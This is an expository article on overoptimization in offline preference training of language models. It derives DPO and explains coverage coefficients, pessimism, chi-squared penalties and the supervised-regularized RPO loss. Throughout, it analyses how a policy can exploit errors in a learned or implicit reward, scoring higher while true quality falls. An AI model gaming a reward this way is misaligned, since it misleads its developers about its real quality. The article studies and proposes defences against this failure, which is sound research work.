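# Pessimistic and Supervised-Regularized Preference Objectives Designed to Resist Overoptimization

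## What is overoptimization in offline preference training, and what would it mean to resist it?

Preference optimization is a late stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between responses instead of from examples to imitate. A developer first trains the model on a large body of text, then fine-tunes it on demonstrations of good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). People or an automated judge then choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the chosen ones. These comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

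The classical way to use the comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer fits a separate reward model to the comparisons, then trains the language model by reinforcement learning to score highly on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that one classification loss could replace both steps. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), fits the language model directly to the pairs and is still in ordinary use. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), for instance, reports using DPO to improve writing, instruction following and safety, with a single pass through over 100,000 pairs.

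During DPO training, the quality of the model's responses can rise early and then fall while the training loss keeps improving. This is called overoptimization. Several groups have proposed modified objectives meant to prevent it, and most support their proposals with a type of theorem from offline reinforcement learning.

### The offline setting

The theory treats a language model as a policy $\pi$, which gives each prompt $x$ a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over complete responses $y$. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the supervised fine-tuned model. The data are $n$ triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$, each containing a prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. "Offline" means that this dataset stays fixed, so nobody labels the new responses that the model produces as it changes.

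Analyses differ on where the preference pairs come from. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that both responses are samples from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, while *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) allows any fixed distribution of pairs. Real datasets are often messier than either assumption. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) points out that the widely used UltraFeedback dataset holds responses from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose response probabilities outsiders cannot compute.

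To connect labels with quality, all of these papers use the Bradley-Terry model. It posits an unknown true reward $r^\star(x,y)$ and makes the probability of preferring one response a sigmoid of the reward difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^\star(x,y_1) - r^\star(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each get half the votes. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response 73% of the votes, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Preferences depend only on the difference in rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference, and DPO depends on this. The true value of a policy is its average true reward, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[r^\star(x,y)]$, which nobody observes during training.

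### Deriving DPO

The derivation starts from the objective of RLHF, which trades reward against distance from the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, which is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over responses sampled from the policy.

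This problem has an exact solution if the policy may be any distribution at all. Define

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

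Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the optimum.

RLHF cannot use this formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. DPO avoids the sum. The Bradley-Terry model needs only a difference of rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is an expression in the policy alone, and maximum likelihood on the pairs yields the DPO loss:

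$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, is the reward function for which the current policy would already be optimal. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with weight $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$, so pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly get the most weight.

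The parameter $\beta$ is the weight on the KL penalty, and small values permit very large departures from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 1. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the better response 73% of their combined probability. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds in its favour become $e^{10}$ to 1, about 22,000 to 1, although labellers still choose the worse response in more than a quarter of comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization, and the Index developers also used 0.1.

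Fitting a policy to preference pairs with DPO amounts to estimating a reward and maximizing it (less the KL penalty) at the same time, and the loss does not distinguish reliable estimates from unreliable ones. This would not matter with unlimited data from a reference policy that gives every response some probability, because the estimated reward $\hat r$ would equal the true reward $r^\star$ up to a shift for each prompt. With finite data, the resulting policy is optimal for $\hat r$, including its errors. Barla and colleagues describe this as a lack of pessimism in both DPO and RLHF.

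### Overoptimization and ordinary overfitting

Overoptimization is a fall in true quality as training continues to improve a learned reward or its implicit equivalent. The standard measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied RLHF. Human labels cost too much for such a study, so Gao et al. used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers to label 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimized a language model against the smaller models while tracking the large model's score. The smaller models' scores kept climbing, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

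Gao and colleagues show that if the learned reward were the true reward plus independent noise, then under mild conditions on the distributions, raising the learned reward would always raise the true reward too, only by less than expected. Such noise therefore can't explain the fall in true reward. The learned reward must have some other kind of error in the region where optimization takes the model.

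DPO has no separate reward model, but in 2023 its inventors noticed a slight decline late in one of their experiments and asked whether it was overoptimization. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives with other loss functions (IPO and SLiC) at seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference policy grew. When $\beta$ allowed a large divergence, the models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. GPT-4 is an imperfect judge and the models are small by present standards, but Barla and colleagues (2026) still treat overoptimization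 as the known defect of DPO that their method must fix.

It is tempting to file this under overfitting, where a model memorizes its training set and does worse on fresh examples of the same kind. The usual remedy is to hold some pairs back and stop when the loss on them turns upward. A small example from Liu and colleagues shows why that can fail. There is one prompt with three possible responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives $a$ and $b$ probability 0.45 each and $c$ the remaining 0.1. The dataset is a single comparison, in which $a$ beats $b$. The DPO loss is then

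$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

and any policy with $\pi(b)=0$ and $\pi(a)>0$ brings it to zero. One such policy always answers $a$. Another answers $a$ half the time and $c$, the worst response, the other half. Held-out comparisons of $a$ with $b$ would not separate the two policies, however many there were, because $c$ appears in none of them.

Overfitting shows up on new data from the same source, but overoptimization depends on what would happen if the model gave responses that the source seldom or never produces. Huang and colleagues therefore call it "a causal or counterfactual phenomenon", citing as support that fresh labels on the model's own current responses reduce it. More data from the old source also help (Gao and colleagues saw less decline with more pairs), but responses that are rare in the source stay rare in the sample. This account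 fits the 2024 experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, in which neither DPO's loss nor its implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs was closely related to win rates. Barla and colleagues likewise regard validation loss as an unreliable signal for when to stop.

A falling curve does not by itself prove overoptimization in this sense, because the form of the objective and the path of gradient descent can also damage a model. Huang and colleagues say they address only the statistical part of the problem, and the guarantees below have the same limit.

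### The coverage coefficient

To say how far the data support a policy, theorists use a coverage coefficient. In the version of Huang and colleagues it is the policy's average density ratio over its own responses:

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Its smallest value is 1, which the reference policy itself attains. Suppose a prompt has two responses, A with reference probability 0.99 and B with 0.01. A policy that gives B probability $q$ has

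$$C^\pi = \frac{q^2}{0.01} + \frac{(1-q)^2}{0.99}.$$

Always answering A gives about 1.01, splitting evenly gives about 25, and always answering B gives 100. The value is higher when a policy relies more on answers with little evidence. Among 500 pairs drawn from this reference policy, only about ten compare A with B, so training can easily leave a wrong estimate of B's reward uncorrected, and a policy that always answers B depends entirely on that estimate.

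The definition earns its place through a short inequality. Let $e(x,y)$ be the error of the estimated reward, and rewrite an average over $\pi$ as a weighted average over $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|e|\right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^2\right]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]} = \sqrt{C^\pi}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}.$$

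The middle step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the last holds because averaging the squared ratio over the reference policy is the same as averaging the ratio over $\pi$. The factor $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]$ is the average squared error on responses like those in the data, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. The factor $\sqrt{C^\pi}$ limits how much the error can grow when the estimate is applied to a different policy. Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for reward differences, which are all that preference data can identify. Some other analyses use the largest density ratio, a stricter measure than the average.

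### Pessimism

Pessimism means judging a policy by a low estimate of its reward wherever the data leave that reward uncertain. The simplest case is a choice among a few options, called "arms", with noisy rewards. For this case, the review *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives the rule as choosing the arm with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the estimated reward minus a margin for uncertainty.

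Suppose option A has an average reward of 0.70 over 400 trials and option B has 0.75 over four. Choosing the highest average means choosing B. A pessimistic rule instead chooses the highest lower bound, which is the average minus a margin for uncertainty. If the margin is one over the square root of the number of trials, the lower bounds are 0.65 for A and 0.25 for B, so the rule chooses A. B may still be better, but the rule accepts that risk to avoid relying on only four trials.

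The reason this works in general takes only a few lines. Let $L(a)$ be a lower bound on the true reward $R(a)$ of every option, let $\hat a$ be the option with the highest $L$, and let $a^\star$ be any option one would like to match. Then

$$R(a^\star) - R(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^\star) - L(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^\star) - L(a^\star).$$

The loss is at most the amount by which the learner underestimates $a^\star$. If the data contain $a^\star$ often, that amount is small, no matter how bad the estimates of the other options are. If a learner instead chooses the option with the highest raw average, its loss also includes the amount by which it overestimates that option. When many options have few trials each, the highest average is quite likely to be the result of luck.

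The rule is hard to apply to language models because almost any particular response appears in the data once or not at all. Without useful counts to take the square root of, a method needs a substitute, such as the density ratio that Huang and colleagues use in chi-squared preference optimization (χPO).

### Single-policy and all-policy concentrability

A guarantee in this field bounds how far the trained policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of a comparator policy $\pi^\star$, any policy one chooses to measure against. For a class $\Pi$ of candidate policies, leaving out constants and the range of the rewards, a guarantee with single-policy concentrability has the form

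$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^\star}\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ counts the candidates. Under all-policy concentrability the comparator's coefficient gives way to the largest in the class, $\max_{\pi\in\Pi} C^\pi$.

For the prompt with responses A and B, a single-policy guarantee against the comparator that always answers A needs data in proportion to 1.01. The all-policy guarantee needs about a hundred times as much, only because the class also contains the policy that always answers B. A learner that ignores uncertainty needs the extra data to ensure that training doesn't land on B by mistake.

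Huang and colleagues note that even greedy maximization of an estimated reward achieves the all-policy form, so achieving it is not evidence in an algorithm's favour. The known analysis of DPO and RLHF in a simplified linear model gives only this form. A weak upper bound does not prove that an algorithm does badly. That requires an example in which it fails, which Huang and colleagues construct for DPO.

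Single-policy concentrability has become the formal meaning of "robust to overoptimization" (Barla and colleagues call it the "theoretical certificate") because it limits how far the final policy can fall below a well-covered comparator. If the comparator $\pi^\star$ is the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the concentrability coefficient is 1, so with enough data training cannot leave the model much worse than it began. Many of these results hold for all comparators at once, so $\pi^\star$ can also be an early checkpoint from the same training run. If the model performed best while still close to the reference policy, that checkpoint is well covered, and the final policy must perform nearly as well as the model did at its peak.

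### The limits of such a guarantee

It does not lead to the best response. Huang and colleagues describe a case with $n$ pairs in which the best response has reference probability $1/(2n)$ and a mediocre one has probability 1/2, so their coverage coefficients are $2n$ and 2. For the best response, the factors of $n$ in the error bound cancel, leaving a constant that more labelling does not reduce. For the mediocre response, the error goes to zero as $n$ grows. With constant probability, the best response never appears in the dataset, and no offline algorithm can avoid this problem. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a worst-case lower bound for every purely offline method, including DPO, that also depends on coverage. An algorithm can still stop the uncovered responses from worsening the result on the covered ones.

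The comparison is also in terms of $r^\star$, the reward behind the labels. If the labellers favoured long answers, then $r^\star$ is higher for long answers, and a policy that grows wordier counts as improving under the theorem. The constants I left out of the formulas above also matter to anyone who wants a usable number, because under the Bradley-Terry model, every bound of this type that Huang and colleagues know of grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. It is also an empirical question whether any policy worth matching has a small coefficient when responses run to hundreds of words.

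Quality also does not have to rise at every training step. The theorems describe the policy that solves the objective exactly within its class, but real training approaches that policy by gradient descent and usually stops before reaching it. Quality may dip along the way and recover, or training may end during the dip. An objective with a single-policy guarantee can therefore have a worse quality curve over one pass through the data than DPO with a well-chosen stopping point, even if its proof is correct.

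## Why does the KL penalty in DPO fail to stop overoptimization?

The KL term that DPO inherits from RLHF exists to keep the policy near the data, where the estimated reward is fairly accurate. To work as pessimism, it would have to be at least as large as the error it guards against, for every policy that training might reach. As before, let $e = \hat r - r^\star$ be the error of the estimated reward. A penalty $P(\pi)$ is pessimistic if the estimated improvement over the reference policy, less the penalty, never exceeds the true improvement:

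$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r] - P(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Rearranging gives $P(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e]$. The right-hand side is how much the average error grows as the policy moves away from the data, and the KL divergence does not bound it.

### The change-of-measure inequality

Write $\rho = \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the density ratio. The growth in average error equals $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(\rho - 1)\,e]$. For each prompt, $\rho - 1$ averages to zero under the reference policy, so subtracting the prompt's mean error $\bar e(x)$ from $e$ changes nothing. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

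$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\rho-1)(e-\bar e)\big] \le \sqrt{2\,D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\cdot \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(e)},$$

where $D_{\chi^2} = \tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(\rho-1)^2]$ is the chi-squared divergence and the variance is taken within each prompt, then averaged over prompts. The coverage coefficient is the same quantity with a shift, $C^\pi = 1 + 2D_{\chi^2}$.

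Preference data can also control the variance, because the variance does not depend on the constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt. Huang and colleagues base their method on a closely related inequality.

For any policy, the two sides are equal when the error is proportional to $\rho - 1$. A penalty that depends only on the policy must therefore be at least as large as the right-hand side to cover every error of variance $v$. A multiple of the chi-squared divergence is large enough, apart from a constant. Since $\sqrt{2D_{\chi^2}v} \le \beta D_{\chi^2} + v/(2\beta)$, the penalty $\beta D_{\chi^2}$ leaves at most $v/(2\beta)$ of the error uncovered, however far the policy moves.

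The KL divergence is at most the logarithm of the coverage coefficient $C^\pi$, because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. A small chi-squared divergence therefore guarantees a small KL divergence, but $C^\pi$ can be very large even when the KL divergence is small.

### One rare response

Suppose a policy gives half its probability to a single response B and scales down all other responses in proportion. The table shows what happens as B becomes rarer under the reference policy. For counting appearances, B stands for a type of response that could occur for any prompt, such as one padded with a particular disclaimer. The last column is calculated assuming B is no better than the alternatives, and shows how much the estimated reward must overrate B for the exact KL-regularized optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ to give it half the probability.

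| Reference probability of B | Expected appearances in 100,000 pairs | KL (nats) | Coverage coefficient | Overestimate needed at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 1.6 | 25 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 3.9 | 2,500 | 0.92 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.2 | 6.2 | 250,000 | 1.38 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.002 | 8.5 | 25 million | 1.84 |

Each hundredfold drop in B's probability adds about 2.3 nats to the KL divergence. The statistical uncertainty about B's reward is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of times B appears, so the same drop increases it roughly tenfold, until the range of the rewards limits it.

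In the one-in-a-million row, suppose the reward estimate for B is too high by 2. The mean squared error on responses like those in the data is then four in a million, which no held-out set would reveal. The KL-regularized optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ still gives B a probability of 99.8%. A pure chi-squared penalty with the same $\beta$ would subtract about 12,500 units of reward for moving half the probability to B, and its optimum gives B a probability of 21 in a million.

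Raising $\beta$ reduces overoptimization, but it also holds back improvements that the data support well. At $\beta = 0.2$, the KL optimum gives B a probability of only 2%. Suppose that on another prompt, a response with reference probability 1 in 100 is truly better by 0.5, and thousands of comparisons confirm it. The KL optimum gives this response 60% at $\beta = 0.1$ but only 11% at $\beta = 0.2$. A chi-squared penalty with $\beta \approx 0.0084$ also gives it 60%, while holding the overrated B at about 0.02%. Huang and colleagues formalize this trade-off in an example with four responses, in which DPO either overoptimizes or stays too close to the reference policy.

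Like any pessimistic rule, the chi-squared penalty would also keep the policy away from the rare response if it really were better by 2.

### Heavy-tailed reward error

The KL penalty is weakest when reward errors have no upper limit and large errors are not very rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$. They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, then for any $M$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, some policy has an average learned reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from the reference policy below $\epsilon$.

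The proof constructs the policy. Pick a threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of all responses with reward above $t$ to $c/t$. The average reward rises by at least about $c$, and the KL cost is at most roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\Pr_{\text{ref}}(U > t)}.$$

Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence goes to zero as $t$ increases. If $\Pr_{\text{ref}}(U>t) = t^{-3}$ and $c = 10$, the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats at a threshold of 1,000 and about 0.0003 nats at a threshold of one million, while the gain is about 15 at both. With an exponential tail, $\Pr_{\text{ref}}(U>t) = e^{-t}$, the KL divergence is about 10 nats at any high threshold.

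If true utility is light-tailed, a policy's utility approaches the reference policy's as the KL divergence between them goes to zero. Its learned reward can therefore be arbitrarily high while its answers are no better than before training, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. In the cubic example, the constructed policy's coverage coefficient rises with the threshold, from about 100,000 to about 100 million. The error in this example has finite variance, so the change-of-measure inequality applies and a chi-squared penalty would prevent this failure. With infinite variance, the inequality gives no protection against it.

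The theorem shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow without limit during training, which could still raise true utility. They worry more about setups that hold KL near a fixed target, though their argument there is informal. The problem cannot occur if the reward is bounded.

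They also prove that if error $X$ and true utility $V$ are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then true utility grows without bound as the penalty weakens. The KL optimum multiplies each response's probability by $e^{U/\beta} = e^{X/\beta}e^{V/\beta}$, and under independence the second factor raises utility regardless of the first.

To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. Rewards looked roughly normal for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on the Llama text, but the result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence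 they found 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in reward.

These tests cover only two reward models and measure the reward rather than its error, and a stronger search might find larger rewards. They still make heavy tails an unlikely explanation for the declines that Gao and colleagues measured in RLHF. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that error and utility are dependent, and give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of utility. Utility is normally distributed, and the reward is exact except on mediocre responses, where it has wide Gaussian noise. Almost all the highest-scoring responses are mediocre ones with large positive noise, so selecting for a very high score yields average utility.

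DPO cannot produce the heavy-tailed reward that the theorem requires. Its implicit reward is $\beta\log\rho$, where the density ratio $\rho$ averages to 1 under the reference policy. By Markov's inequality, the probability that $\rho$ exceeds $e^{t/\beta}$ is at most $e^{-t/\beta}$. This is also the probability bound for the reward exceeding $t$, so the reward's upper tail is at least as thin as an exponential. DPO can still badly overrate a rare response, as in the table.

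### Failure results for DPO and for greedy policies

A KL penalty also has to act on the policy's own responses, and DPO never samples any. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) compares DPO with online RLHF, which fits a reward model to the same fixed pairs but samples from the current policy to compute the KL term. It proves that DPO needs "global coverage", meaning a bound on the density ratio of every possible policy. Without it, DPO can score poorly on the KL-regularized objective, and its policy can even have infinite KL divergence from the reference policy.

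DPO is derived from a KL-penalized objective, but its loss evaluates density ratios only on responses in the dataset, as the example with three responses and one comparison showed. An older construction of this failure required unbounded reward errors and labellers who never disagree. Song and colleagues show that it can also occur with bounded rewards and ordinary noisy labels.

For online RLHF they need only "local" coverage, a limit on the density ratios of policies within a given KL divergence of the reference. But that limit can be very large. They note that a policy with KL divergence $\varepsilon$ can have a density ratio of roughly $e^{\varepsilon/\pi(y\mid x)}$ on a response $y$, which is about 22,000 for a divergence of 1 nat and a response that the policy gives 10% of the time. Their remedy adds fresh unlabelled samples to DPO so that training can control the KL divergence directly.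 This enforces the KL penalty, which DPO alone does not do, but the penalty itself is still weak.

Another frequently cited lower bound applies to a greedy policy with no KL penalty, which corresponds to $\beta \to 0$. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) constructs a problem with four actions in which a policy that picks the action with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best action by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. Maximizing the worst-case value over a confidence set of reward functions instead makes the shortfall shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Huang and colleagues cite this work for the claim that PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and DPO need all-policy coverage, but Zhu and colleagues offer their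 analysis as a rationale for penalties that keep a policy near its starting point.

### Newer guarantees for KL-regularized learning

Work since 2025 qualifies the claim that KL-regularized methods need data that cover every policy. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified problem in which a learner sees a context, picks one action and receives a noisy reward, and extends the results to pairwise preferences. Its algorithm fits the reward, subtracts a margin that is larger where the data are thin, and applies the usual KL formula, $\hat\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/\beta}$. The data need to cover only one policy well, the optimum of the KL-regularized objective.

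The shortfall is at most $1/\beta$ times the average squared error of $\hat r$ under some policy between the optimum and the learned one. The data may cover that intermediate policy poorly, so without a margin this error can be large. With high probability, the margin keeps $\hat r$ below the true reward everywhere, so moving from the optimum towards the learned policy lowers the probability of the actions with the largest errors. The average squared error is therefore highest under the optimum, which the data cover.

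DPO has no such margin, and in effect plugs its fitted reward into the KL formula. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) reports that the known fast guarantees for such plug-in estimators require either all-policy coverage or an amount of data exponential in $1/\beta$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the KL formula never produces a density ratio above $e^{1/\beta}$, so the data cover every policy it can output to within that factor. This limit is about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$, 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 485 million at $\beta = 0.05$. For the mixture of chi-squared and KL penalties that Huang and colleagues use, the limit grows only like $1 + 1/\beta$.

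All of these fast guarantees measure the regularized objective, reward minus the KL penalty, and not the true reward. So does *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026), which also treats single-policy coverage as necessary and sufficient. The two measures are linked. If $\hat\pi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best regularized value, then for any comparator $\pi$

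$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \varepsilon + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The last term is zero when the learner is compared with the reference policy, so a learner with such a guarantee does not end up much worse than it started. When it is compared with an early checkpoint 5 nats from the reference policy, at $\beta = 0.1$, the guarantee allows it to be worse by 0.5, in which case labellers would prefer the checkpoint's response 62% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ shrinks that term but raises the data requirement, both directly and because the regularized optimum moves further from the reference policy.

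The chi-squared penalty needs no coverage condition and no margin when performance is measured by its own regularized objective. Zhao and colleagues prove this for a family of penalties that includes it, and also prove that KL cannot avoid some dependence on coverage. In their simulations, changing the coverage shifted the KL-regularized learner's error but barely affected the chi-squared learner's. They attribute this to the stronger penalty keeping both the learned policy and the optimum close to the reference, so part of the advantage comes from a less ambitious target.

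## When does adding a supervised likelihood term to DPO provably help?

In the earlier example with one comparison, where response a beats response b, a policy can minimize the DPO loss and still give probability to the unseen bad response c. Liu and colleagues add a second term to the loss, $-\log\pi(a)$, the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss with a as the demonstration. With any positive weight on this term, the only minimizer is the policy that always answers a.

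The extra term contains no information about c, so it would have the same effect if c were the best of the three responses. With rewards of 1 and 0.5, the one labeller picks b 38% of the time, and the policy would then end up always answering b. The term moves the policy towards the preferred responses in the data and away from responses that don't appear in the data.

The likelihood term can also use samples from the reference policy instead of chosen responses. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of $\pi(a)$ to $\pi(b)$. For any fixed ratio, the likelihood loss on reference samples is lowest when a and b keep their total reference probability of 0.9, so c stays at exactly 10% whatever the weight. DPO plus a likelihood term on some set of responses is known as DPO+SFT. Liu and colleagues call their version Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO) and derive it from a pessimistic problem.

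### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from a search for the best policy against an adversarially chosen reward function. Let $\mathcal R$ be a class of candidate reward functions and $\mathcal L_D(r)$ the average negative log-likelihood of the labels under the Bradley-Terry model with reward $r$. The policy to find is

$$\hat\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\eta\Big(\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)+\mathcal L_D(r)\Big\}.$$

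For each policy, the inner minimization searches for a reward function that rates the policy poorly but still fits the comparisons. If the data determine how good the policy's responses are, no function that rates them much lower fits well. If the data contain little information about them, a function can give them low rewards with almost no loss in likelihood, and the policy scores badly. The parameter $\eta$ sets the weight on the policy's value relative to the fit. The policy's value is measured relative to that of a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

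This problem is hard to solve for a language model. Suppose for now that the maximization and the minimization can change places. The inner problem is then the KL-regularized RLHF objective for a fixed reward, whose optimum is $\pi_r \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ and whose value is $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. What remains is a minimization over rewards:

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb E_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-r(x,y')+\beta\log Z_r(x)\big]+\mathcal L_D(r)\Big\}.$$

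Now substitute $r = \beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z_r$, as in the derivation of DPO. In the first term the two copies of $\beta\log Z_r$ cancel and leave $-\beta\log\pi_r(y'\mid x)$ plus a constant. In the second they cancel because $\mathcal L_D$ uses only reward differences. The result is a loss in the policy alone:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{RPO}}(\pi)=\eta\beta\;\mathbb E_{x,\,y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y'\mid x)\big]+\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi).$$

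The extra term depends on the baseline only through samples, and Liu and colleagues use the chosen responses as those samples. The term therefore needs no new data, and it adds no computation because DPO already computes the log-probability of every chosen response.

### What the term changes in a gradient step

Take the chosen responses as the baseline and write $w=\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w))$ for the weight that DPO puts on a pair, a number between 0 and 1. One step of gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

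$$\beta\Big[(w+\eta)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-w\,\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\Big].$$

With $\eta=0$ this is DPO, and the step always points along the difference of the two gradients. Changing $\beta$ changes the step's length, which is why Liu and colleagues say that $\beta$ rescales the gradient while $\eta$ turns it. This holds for a single pair, but in a batch $\beta$ changes $w$ by different amounts for different pairs, so it can also turn the total step.

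As the model learns to separate a pair, $w$ goes to zero and the DPO step shrinks, but the likelihood term keeps pushing up the chosen response with the same weight. Liu and colleagues chose $\eta=0.005$ by comparing models on held-out prompts. With this value, the push up on the chosen response is only 1% stronger than the push down on the rejected one at the start of training, when $w=0.5$. It becomes twice as strong when $w=0.005$, and by then the implicit reward already ranks the pair correctly by a margin of 5.3.

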